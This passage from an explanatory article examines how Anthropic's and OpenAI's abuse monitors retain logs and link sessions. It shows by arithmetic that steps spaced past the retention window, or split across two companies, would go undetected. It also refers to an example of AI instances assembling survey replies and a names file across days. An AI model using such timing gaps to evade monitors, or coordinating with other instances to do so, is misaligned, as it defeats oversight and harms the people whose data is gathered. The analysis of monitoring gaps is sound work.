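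Many customers in regulated industries found this hard to accept. Some hold legal or medical material that only their own cleared staff may read. Under Anthropic's newer system, customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems analyse a recent window of traffic, and any flags go to the customer's staff. Until the system is ready, eligible customers get zero retention on two of the covered models. OpenAI's version sends OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem, and the customer decides whether to share more.

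These arrangements let a monitor link one customer's sessions without giving the provider's staff access to the text. Neither announcement states whether the monitor can compare records from different customers. If it can't, an effort split between accounts at two companies would again look like two unrelated pieces.

The length of the memory also limits what the monitor can find. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse for up to 30 days by default. Suppose a monitor calls its judge when five related suspicious records are in memory at once. With 30 days of memory, it can catch an effort that takes one step every seven days, because the five steps span 28 days. If the steps are eight days apart, the monitor deletes the first record before the fifth arrives and never calls the judge. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic's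 customers will be able to store the data under their own retention policies. If a customer set a limit of seven days, the five steps would have to be less than two days apart for the monitor to catch them.

Anthropic may keep content longer if its automated systems have flagged it, and OpenAI may if that is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. These exceptions preserve records that someone already has reason to distrust. The survey replies looked harmless when the first instance saved them, so their record would expire after 30 days. If another instance added the names file on day 31, the monitor would miss the connection unless it also checked what was still in the folder.
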